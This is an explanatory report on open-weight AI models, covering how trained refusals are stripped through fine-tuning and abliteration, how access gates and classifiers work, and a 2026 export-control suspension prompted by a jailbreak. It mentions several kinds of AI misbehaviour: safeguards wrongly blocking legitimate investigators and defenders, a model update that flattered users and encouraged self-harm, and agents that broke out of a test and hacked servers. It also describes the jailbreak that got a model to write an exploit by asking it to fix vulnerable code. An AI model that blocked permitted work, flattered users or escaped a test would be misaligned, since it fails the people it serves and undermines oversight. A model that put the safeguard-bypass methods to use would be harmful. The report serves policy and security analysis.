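# Open-weight AI models without guardrails and the limits of restricting access to frontier models

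## What open weights are and what an access restriction controls

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone can download, run and modify. By contrast, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to themselves and let people use the models over the internet. During 2026 developers and governments moved to tighten access to the most capable models. Anthropic offered one of them, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations for defensive security work, and China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure, according to Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Such restrictions work only while someone other than the user controls the copy of the model in use, so they don't work on a copy the user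 has downloaded.

A hosted chatbot will most likely decline to explain how to make explosives from household items. An open-weight model that someone has altered to remove its refusals, running on a private computer, will answer the same question. NPR described this contrast at the end of May, in a story that Michigan Public ran as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Users sometimes get past a hosted chatbot's refusals with clever phrasing, but the chatbot's developer can see the exchange and act on it, whereas the developer of the downloaded model never learns of the question.

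### Weights, open and closed

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters a model uses to process inputs and generate outputs. In practice they are a large file. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, has 116.8 billion parameters. They take up 60.8 GiB and fit on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025). Anyone with the file and a suitable machine can run the model without anything further from OpenAI.

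People often call open-weight models "open source", usually inaccurately. According to Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026), the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires information about the training data, the code and the parameters, in enough detail for others to use, study, modify and share the system. Few developers publish all of that. Meta, for instance, releases its Llama models under a restrictive licence, with the code for running them but not the code for training them. Researchers cannot reproduce or audit the training from the weights alone, but the distinction hardly matters for access control, because someone who wants to use a model without supervision needs only the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the publication of weights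 as sufficient for an open release. The framework was produced jointly by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so users can reach the model only through a service the developer controls. Developers of closed models allow different degrees of access. Google kept its Flamingo model entirely in-house, Midjourney offers its image model through an application, and Anthropic lets other companies' software send requests to Claude through a programming interface, or API. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-5, which means training it further on their own examples, without giving them the weights. In all these cases, the developer controls what happens on the machines that run the model. An access gate, a rule that admits only some users to a hosted model or to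 some of its capabilities, depends on this control.

### Safeguards in the model and around it

"Guardrails" is a loose term for anything that stops a model from helping with harmful requests, and it covers two kinds of safeguard. A model-level safeguard is part of the weights. The usual example is learned refusal: the developer trains the model to decline certain requests, and every copy of the weights includes that training. A system-level safeguard is one the host applies outside the model, such as a classifier (a separate program that screens requests or answers for signs of harm), a monitoring team or an account ban. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems, and it warned that they might need extra safeguards to replicate the "system-level protections" of its own service.

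Most of what a host can do about misuse depends on monitoring. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic needed to see the traffic to do this, and a developer receives no traffic from a model running on a private machine.

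Classifiers offer little more protection. A developer can publish one alongside the weights, which Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider well worth doing in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, but they add that a user who has the model can trivially disable the filter. Identity checks, usage limits and bans all require an account. OpenAI, for example, banned the YouTuber PewDiePie twice while he was building an AI assistant for home computers, at least once for distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. The assistant is a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-9B altered to remove its refusals, according to Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs*. OpenAI could close his account, but neither OpenAI nor Alibaba has a comparable way to switch off the copy on his machine.

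Finally, a host can patch or withdraw a model, and Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could publish an improved version but could not make anyone adopt it.

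Some safeguards survive the publication of a model's weights. Learned refusals stay in the file until somebody removes them, though removal is often cheap and quick. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model refused a few times, and testers got past the refusals by asking again. Knowledge that the developer filtered out of the training data is also missing from every copy, and seems harder for an attacker to put back than refusals are to remove. System-level safeguards can survive in places too, because a company that runs an open-weight model for its staff or customers can monitor and filter as strictly as any closed developer. Microsoft and NVIDIA urge companies to do so in joint guidance, which says a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally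 enforceable", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. After publication, a filter applies only where the people running the model choose to install it, and someone planning an attack has no reason to.

Customers can also override the guardrails of a closed, hosted model through the developer's own fine-tuning service, as Tse and colleagues point out. However, the host still has the means to detect this and shut the service off.

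### Why a release cannot be undone

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot undo the release. Hugging Face and GitHub, the main sites for sharing models and code, can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues regard that as a real obstacle to casual misuse. But anyone who saved a copy can keep running it or post it elsewhere. The same is true of altered copies. Most users could not remove a model's safeguards themselves, but one competent team can do it and republish the result for others to download.

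Testing before release matters more for open weights than for a hosted model, because a host can correct a mistaken safety verdict once the first signs of trouble appear and a publisher of weights cannot. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI simulated an attacker by fine-tuning internal copies of the model for harmful work in biology, chemistry and hacking, then measuring how capable they became. Its safety advisers concluded that even these copies fell short of the level the company classes as "High" capability. Risk also accumulates across releases, since several that each look acceptable can together increase it substantially.

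Publishing weights is irreversible, and some developers now delay or avoid it. Z.AI first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then opened a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model without weights. Private weights can still be stolen, however. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief would have the same access to a model's weights as someone who downloads published ones, and the stolen model might be far more capable.

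### What open weights are good for

Most reasons for wanting a model's weights have nothing to do with evading refusals. The most obvious is privacy, since an organisation that runs the model on its own machines can use it on sensitive records without sending them to a third party. It can also use the model without a reliable internet connection.

Open-weight models can also cost less to run. AISI measured the cost of using 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in a simulated network attack. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost about $85, and the open-weight GLM-5.2, which got about as far, cost an estimated $46. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 but made less progress. These figures use the developers' advertised prices for hosted use. Someone who runs the weights privately pays only for computing.

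Users can also fine-tune an open-weight model for legal drafting, medical notes, or a minority language that no large developer supports. Some research on how models work internally requires access to the weights, which hosted services do not provide, and AISI says its Model Transparency team relies on such access for part of its work. Outsiders can check a developer's claims and look for flaws with the same tools an attacker would use. Models without refusals also have legitimate uses. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, told NPR that law enforcement may use them to simulate possible attacks.

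Open weights also make users less dependent on a supplier. A provider can change or withdraw a hosted model whenever it chooses, while a downloaded model stays as it is. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked its servers, Hugging Face turned to a commercial model for help with the investigation. The provider's guardrails blocked its staff, so they switched to GLM-5.2, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. CBS News reports that the guardrails had mistaken the investigators' work for an attempted attack. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one of the programs that strip refusals, objects more broadly that hosted models let a very small set of companies decide what is acceptable to ask.

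More than 70 companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic did not sign, but in *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". That condition matters, and Bengio and colleagues attach much the same one when they write that the benefits of release may outweigh its added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous. Tse and colleagues cite that judgement without the condition, in a framework for the most capable open models, which are the most likely to fail it.

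### The argument for restricting access

Restricting a model means giving up some of these benefits, and it shuts out legitimate users along with the others, so it needs a justification. The usual one has four links:

1. The restricted model can do something dangerous.
2. No freely available model can do the same.
3. The gate holds against the users whom it should stop.
4. Defenders put the resulting delay to use.

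The justification requires all four to be true, and the damage depends on which one is false. If the model is harmless, the restriction burdens users without preventing harm. If a free model can do the same things, an attacker can use that one, and the restriction mostly inconveniences people who respect it. If the restriction fails to keep attackers out, they may have the capability while some defenders do not. If nobody prepares during the delay, the harm arrives later but is no smaller, which is worth something, but much less than the restriction's advocates hope.

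Evaluators test whether a model is dangerous by giving it dangerous tasks. AISI, for example, counts how many steps a model completes of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation has no active defenders, so completing every step would not prove that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

Whether a free model can do the same is a question of marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow. Evaluators can test open-weight models on the same tasks, but for a fair comparison they should measure the most that a skilled attacker could get out of the weights, rather than what the model does as released. AISI found in mid-2026 that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, so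 a claim that no free model can do something may be true when a closed model launches and false within a year.

How well an access restriction works depends on who is trying to get past it. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's own. A check that stops ordinary users may do nothing to stop the best-resourced actors. Testers can test a restriction by trying to bypass it. Hosts can also count the accounts they have banned, though that count omits everyone they failed to notice.

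How defenders use the delay is probably the hardest thing to measure. The preparation window is the part of the delay when defenders can work with a capability before it is freely available. Evidence that they used it would be the flaws they repaired and the systems they replaced in that time, and it would have to cover defenders without access as well as those the developer admits. Each time a developer tightens access to keep out attackers, it risks excluding more defenders, as Hugging Face found when a commercial model's safeguards blocked its investigators during an incident.

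## Company access gates and export controls on hosted models

A developer that hosts a model can restrict who gets an account, what the model does for account holders, or both. Anthropic did both in June 2026 with a single underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few trusted organisations and offered Claude Fable 5, which has many more, to the public. Three days later the US government applied export controls to both versions, and every customer lost access for at least two weeks.

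### Choosing who gets access

Mythos 5 went to partners in Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview since April 2026. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over fifteen countries, according to a copy of its home page in Robelk's *Fable 5 is nothing besides expensive loops*. In a limited release like this, the developer checks and then trusts each organisation, so it doesn't have to judge whether each request is honest, and partners can get help with requests that a public model would refuse.

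The weakness is that the partner's staff decide how to use the model. A dishonest employee or an intruder with a stolen password has the same access as an honest member of the security team. Each new partner adds to that risk, so the developer has a reason to keep the list short, but that excludes most of the people who have systems to defend. Even with 150 new partners, Glasswing can include only a tiny share of the hospitals, water companies and small software firms that attackers target.

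A developer can reach more defenders by verifying people individually, as OpenAI's Daybreak programme does for cybersecurity work. Such a programme has to establish who applicants are and what they want the model for. Someone with convincing false papers can pass the identity check. A stated purpose proves little, because someone paid to test companies' defences asks for much the same help as someone planning to break in.

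Even a reliable check covers only the account holder. A law firm's alert republished on Mondaq points out that requests also reach a model through programming interfaces, companies' internal tools and autonomous agents, so employees and contractors may be using it indirectly. Some unwelcome customers also appear to get accounts. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek systematically query its models to copy their abilities, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes.

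### Opening the model and blocking requests

Fable 5 was open to ordinary customers, so its restrictions had to apply to requests rather than to people. Anthropic trained the model to decline some requests, and classifiers check each exchange as it happens. If a classifier detects what looks like harmful hacking work in the request or the answer, it stops Fable 5 from responding. Since July, the user then gets a notice, and the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can check past use for signs of misuse.

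These requests are hard to classify because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. Anthropic blocks plainly dangerous requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). It also blocks ambiguous requests, such as one to find vulnerabilities, which defenders make every day. As a safety margin, it blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Honest programmers therefore get refusals by design, much as Hugging Face's investigators did from a commercial model in July.

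The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. Anthropic grades them by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something inside the safety margin, which is probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Before the launch, testers from Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

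Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a way around its safeguards. It aims to make this difficult, detect it quickly and shut the attacker out. This is a realistic plan for a company hosting a model. But the difference between the public model and the restricted one lasts only as long as the safeguards do, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model.

In September 2026, OpenAI combined refusals with access by application. The public version of its GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to offer a version with less restrictive safeguards through Daybreak. Defenders whose requests are refused can apply for that version, though attackers can apply too.

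### What counts as an export

In June 2026 the US government used export law to impose its own restrictions on access to Anthropic's models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover commodities, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product or program. Sending a controlled item out of the country (an export) or from one foreign country to another (a reexport) may need a licence.

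An export can also take place without anything leaving the country. If a California company shows controlled source code to an engineer who is an Indian citizen without US permanent residence, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. In a 2016 rule cited by Harvard Law Review, BIS explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely potential access is not one either, because it reveals nothing about the underlying technology. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

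The export regulations largely exclude published material, including software that its makers have distributed widely. This exception reflects the First Amendment's protection of access to information. A developer may therefore need a licence to send model weights privately to one foreign customer, but does not need one to post them online for every country.

BIS publishes most of its controls, so companies can look up whether they need a licence. But it can also notify a single company, through a confidential "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular item. BIS sent one to the chip maker Nvidia in April 2025, and the only public record was Nvidia's own filing to investors, according to National Law Review. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that such letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review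 ordinary licence applications, as S&P Global (2026) reported. BIS can therefore act quickly in an emergency, but no other department has to check its reasoning before a company must obey.

### The control on closed weights

When Commerce wrote to Anthropic, the regulations already contained a control on AI weights. BIS had added it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mainly with chips. The control, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. Developers would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, and BIS would have denied licences by default for all but a short list of allied countries. The control also covered weights that foreign developers trained in facilities built around American AI chips.

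ECCN 4E091 did not cover models whose weights are freely available to the public, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) explained. BIS probably had no alternative, since a licence cannot keep a file in the country once anyone can download it. The control therefore applied only to developers who kept their weights private. It would have regulated where they could send and store a model, which helps against theft and careless transfers, but it would not have restricted published models of the same ability.

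The rule also would not have regulated ordinary use of a hosted model. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that it covered model weights, not models. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* describes the provision that came closest to controlling a service, in which BIS presumed that certain cloud computing services would lead to an unauthorised export of a controlled model. It concerned companies that rent out computing power for AI development, not people who type questions into a chatbot.

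BIS never enforced any of this. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, it announced that it was rescinding the rule, but it issued only a press release and an instruction not to enforce, and the text stayed in the regulations. Harvard Law Review nonetheless treats the control as gone by the time of the Anthropic letter. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. BIS formally rescinded the original rule in mid-November 2026, in an interim rule on foreign companies' remote use of American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The interim rule was to take effect on publication, which BIS had scheduled for 19 November.

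In June 2026, Commerce could therefore have revived a published control on Anthropic's weights without writing a new rule. But this would not have achieved Commerce's aim, because Anthropic's foreign customers never receive the weights.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It immediately required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether a customer abroad, a customer in the United States or an employee. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, and a breach could bring criminal and civil penalties, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) cited reports that the White House gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

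Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. A billing address doesn't establish citizenship, and many requests come through another company's software. Anthropic therefore responded to the order about foreigners by switching off both models for all users worldwide, including Americans. It protested that Fable 5 was a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

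The order also cut off the laboratory's own engineers who were on temporary work visas. Citizens and permanent residents kept access, because the regulations do not count them as foreign persons, wherever they were born. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, therefore overstate the effect when they argue that such a ban locks most American laboratories' engineers out of their own best models because up to 70 percent of the technical staff at the leading ones are foreign-born.

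### What the Amazon researchers found

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon has not published the report, so outsiders depend on accounts from people who have read it. According to Anthropic, the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

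*Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes a blog post by Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has read the report. According to her, the researchers first asked Fable 5 to review some code for security issues, and it refused. They then asked it to fix the code, which contained publicly known vulnerabilities and others they had planted, and it did. Moussouris doesn't consider this a real jailbreak, since defenders need to be able to ask a model to fix vulnerable code.

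The technique's importance depends on what it gave an attacker that other models did not. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own older Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the exploit. Kimi K2.7 comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer to which the letter did not apply. If these results are right, the order did not keep attackers from getting the help the report described, because they could get it from other models. Anthropic ran the tests itself and badly wanted this outcome, but it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, either of which could have repeated the tests and contradicted it.

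The government's concern went beyond the contents of one report. Commerce's letter cited an unacceptable risk that foreign military-intelligence services would get hold of the models. Mayer Brown doubts much of the letter's legal basis but accepts that the models' reported ability to attack software gives this finding some factual support. There is also a reasonable argument for acting early. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a broad enough jailbreak of the public version might expose the abilities that Anthropic reserved for its partners. Officials had just seen one safeguard fail and could reasonably doubt the others.

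Kessler defended the decision before Congress in July. A member asked him about a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny it, but he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, as the body that makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, since strong safeguards may still be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model. But S&P Global's account of the hearing doesn't include the evaluation's findings, so it is hard to tell whether the government had seen more than the Amazon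 report.

### The objections from Anthropic and security leaders

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed it the same evening. It argued that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a widely used model, and that the same standard would halt nearly every new release because no developer's safeguards are perfect. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that month that the government should be able to block the release of models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought Amodei presumably did not have this "standardless export letter" in mind.

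Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised a protest letter from cybersecurity professionals to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* had over 40 signatures on Sunday 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 two days later. Signatories included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the National Security Agency. The signatories asked the government to lift the controls and to assess AI risks through an open, scientific process. They argued that other leading models had the weakness Amazon found, and that the order had deprived defenders of the best models without really reducing risk.

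Attackers also lost Fable 5, and how much that hurt them depends on how much better it was than the models they could still use. It may have been no better for someone trying to evade the safeguards, since Anthropic says that Fable 5 as released offers no unique offensive abilities. Defenders who were Glasswing partners lost more than other defenders, because they had Mythos 5 with fewer restrictions. Stamos also worried about the effect on later models. He told Axios, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

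### How access came back

Commerce first relaxed the order for Mythos 5, the more dangerous of the two models in practice. In a second letter on 26 June, quoted by Tech Policy Press, Lutnick removed the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex and for their foreign employees. He also let Anthropic's foreign employees use the model again. Anthropic said the listed organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter contained nothing about Fable 5. On 30 June Commerce ended the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

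By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases. Moussouris had warned that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defence. She seems to have been too pessimistic about the specific technique, though the figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks new ones. She was largely right that a fix would make the model less useful for defence, since by Anthropic's own account the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

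The episode also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposed scale would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an actual attack, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion is the marginal-risk test, and the Amazon technique would score low on it if Anthropic's retests are right. If the government and the company had agreed on such a scale beforehand, they would at least have had shared criteria for debating how serious the technique was.

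In July, Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions, and Anthropic was working with the government to restore access for other partners, including foreign ones. OpenAI also reportedly accepted the government's right to approve certain customers, according to National Law Review. An executive order of 2 June lets developers volunteer to show the government a model up to 30 days before release and choose trusted early users together with officials. Kessler testified, according to S&P Global, that BIS can restrict the models of developers who don't take this route, and that the industry now knows this. The programme is barely voluntary if officials can shut off the product of a company that declines, and companies no longer have sole control over who can use their models.

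### Is access to a hosted model an export?

Commerce had the power to issue the June letter only if giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it. A user of Fable 5 sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review considers it a stretch to call that a release of the model's technology. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code, and Mayer Brown notes that companies rely on those opinions, which were still on BIS's website. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS authority over remote access. The bill suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked this authority, though they may only have wanted to remove doubt.

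Commerce might argue that access lets a foreign laboratory copy the model through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, from which an engineer can sometimes recover source code. The regulations still do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. This reading of the rules seems right to the extent that the exclusion is explicit and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. But copying through distillation may be much more practical than the comparison suggests, and Anthropic's own complaints about foreign laboratories would help Commerce make that argument.

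Rozenshtein has also raised the possibility that any of the model's answers could itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop another controlled item. This avoids the question of whether anything is released, since the user receives the answer. The theory would fit an answer containing a design for a controlled weapon much better than one helping with a spreadsheet. But Commerce required a licence for the two models as a whole, and it did not say which controlled items their answers would help anyone develop.

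The letter's scope is a separate problem. One of the two provisions Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for that. The other provision, in the 2018 statute, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It fits a powerful new model better, but it does not settle whether access to the model is an export.

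Anthropic might also have invoked the exclusion for widely disseminated software, which Harvard Law Review calls "a plausible out". But that would be hard to reconcile with its main, stronger argument that the public received only Fable 5's answers. To use the exclusion, Anthropic would have to say that the public received the software itself. The exclusion suits a model like gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people have downloaded.

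Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, partly on the ground that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later but has not retreated from its broader claim of authority over remote access. BIS asserted that authority again in its November rule on chips, although, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, the Remote Access Security Act had still not become law. The authority would have a practical use, because a foreign intelligence service could use a hosted model to write exploits even if the weights never left the United States.

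### The release of GLM-5.2

While both of Anthropic's models were switched off, Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which places few conditions on users. Graylin and Rosenwasser date the release to 13 June, the day after the letter. Other accounts give 16 June, and National Law Review says only mid-June. Whichever date is right, customers who had lost Fable 5 could soon download a capable model that American officials could not turn off.

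Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the controls, argue that the timing was not a coincidence. Z.AI marketed GLM-5.2 as offering access without borders. Around the same time, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as free of export-control risk. The shutdown may well have influenced the advertising, and perhaps the release dates. But it can't have produced the models, because nobody trains one in a few days, and GLM-5.2 would have come out that summer whatever Commerce did.

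At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could switch off a model from one day to the next, it would harm both American AI companies and the economies that depend on them. GLM-5.2 made that warning more than theoretical by giving foreign businesses an alternative to American models.

The security lesson is less clear, because GLM-5.2 was weaker than the suspended models. CAISI judged it comparable overall to Opus 4.6, an American model about six months older. Restricting Mythos 5 therefore still had some value against attackers who needed something that only Mythos 5 could do. However, Anthropic was already restricting Mythos 5 before the government's order. The order also took Fable 5 away from the public and Mythos 5 away from the defenders Anthropic had chosen. Some American organisations among those defenders regained access after two weeks,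 and the others waited longer.

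## Why guardrails come off downloaded models and what might make them hold

Everyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June 2026 got the same guardrails, which were refusals that Z.AI had trained into the weights. A published model's protection therefore depends on how well such refusals survive when other people edit the weights, and so far they have survived badly. Researchers have tried several ways to build sturdier protection, and the most successful suits biology much better than hacking.

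### Why learned refusals are easy to undo

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model picks up facts and skills by learning to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Post-training is much shorter and shapes the model's behaviour, so that it holds a conversation, follows instructions and declines certain requests.

Refusal training happens in the second stage and doesn't remove the knowledge the model would have used to answer. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people in policy, describes refusal as "a thin behavioral layer" over knowledge that stays in the weights. Research on fine-tuning supports this description. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 study by Jain and others, which found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a minimal "wrapper" over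 them, and a little more fine-tuning on a relevant task can revive a capability that seemed to be gone.

This makes guardrails cheap to remove. Most organisations can't afford pretraining, but removing a model's refusals doesn't require repeating it, because the downloaded file already contains the results. It only requires reversing a small change that the developer made at the end of training. The cost depends mostly on the size of that change, and hardly at all on what the developer spent on the model.

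A jailbreak gets around a model's refusal training but leaves it in place, so the user may have to find a new trick when the old one fails. Altering the weights to remove refusals stops the model from declining requests in general, and every copy of the altered file behaves the same way. One common form of refusal removal is called abliteration.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data unintentionally weakened models' safety training. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own paperwork could weaken its safeguards without noticing.

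### What removal costs and what an altered model keeps

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises the early experiments. One team undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing. Another team needed only about a hundred training examples to undo a model's safety training.

Developers have had years to improve their refusal training since Llama 2 came out in 2023, but guardrails do not seem to have become much harder to remove. When the *Financial Times* tried removing them with the security company Alice in May 2026, it took under ten minutes.

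Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to do even that much, because they can download one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models whose guardrails have been deliberately removed. Hundreds of them are derived from OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Removing a model's refusals need not ruin the model, which is partly why it matters. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, where Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss-120b further until it refused almost no unsafe requests. They report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that, with only mild adjustment of the training settings, the model kept its scores on benchmarks such as a test of graduate-level science questions. However, they used OpenAI's own training systems, and a hobbyist's version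 may well lose more of its ability.

Refusals can also hide a model's knowledge. OpenAI's researchers gave gpt-oss a set of long written questions about biological threats, and the released version scored zero because of its refusals. After they removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored higher than the human experts OpenAI used for comparison. Some of that improvement came from the extra training, and some came from knowledge the released model already had.

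Tse and colleagues use the term "safety gap" for the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. They cite evidence that the gap widens as models get larger, probably because larger models have learned more dangerous capabilities that their refusals would otherwise block. If so, removing safeguards would do more damage with each generation of models, even if removal techniques never improved. Larger models are also harder to alter and run, so fewer people can do this themselves, but that doesn't limit how many can use an altered model through somebody else's server.

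### Models that refuse little to begin with

An attacker may not need to alter a model to get past its guardrails. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the model on its own servers with no added filters, much as a private user would. It first asked 30 questions about hacking, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. The model still refused most when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which also tended to make its answers less detailed.

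CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten practical tasks, and it never refused. In each one, the model received a flawed version of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and had up to 300 turns to write the most powerful exploit it could.

The obvious difference is that nobody told the model the exploits were for a crime. A security engineer might set the same task to find out how serious a flaw is. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive hacking when a request isn't overtly malicious, and an attacker has no reason to make it so. Whether Z.AI should have trained the model to refuse such tasks is unclear, since defenders would then lose the help too, as some did with Fable 5. But without that training, GLM-5.2's refusals would do little to hinder a competent attacker, even before anyone removed them.

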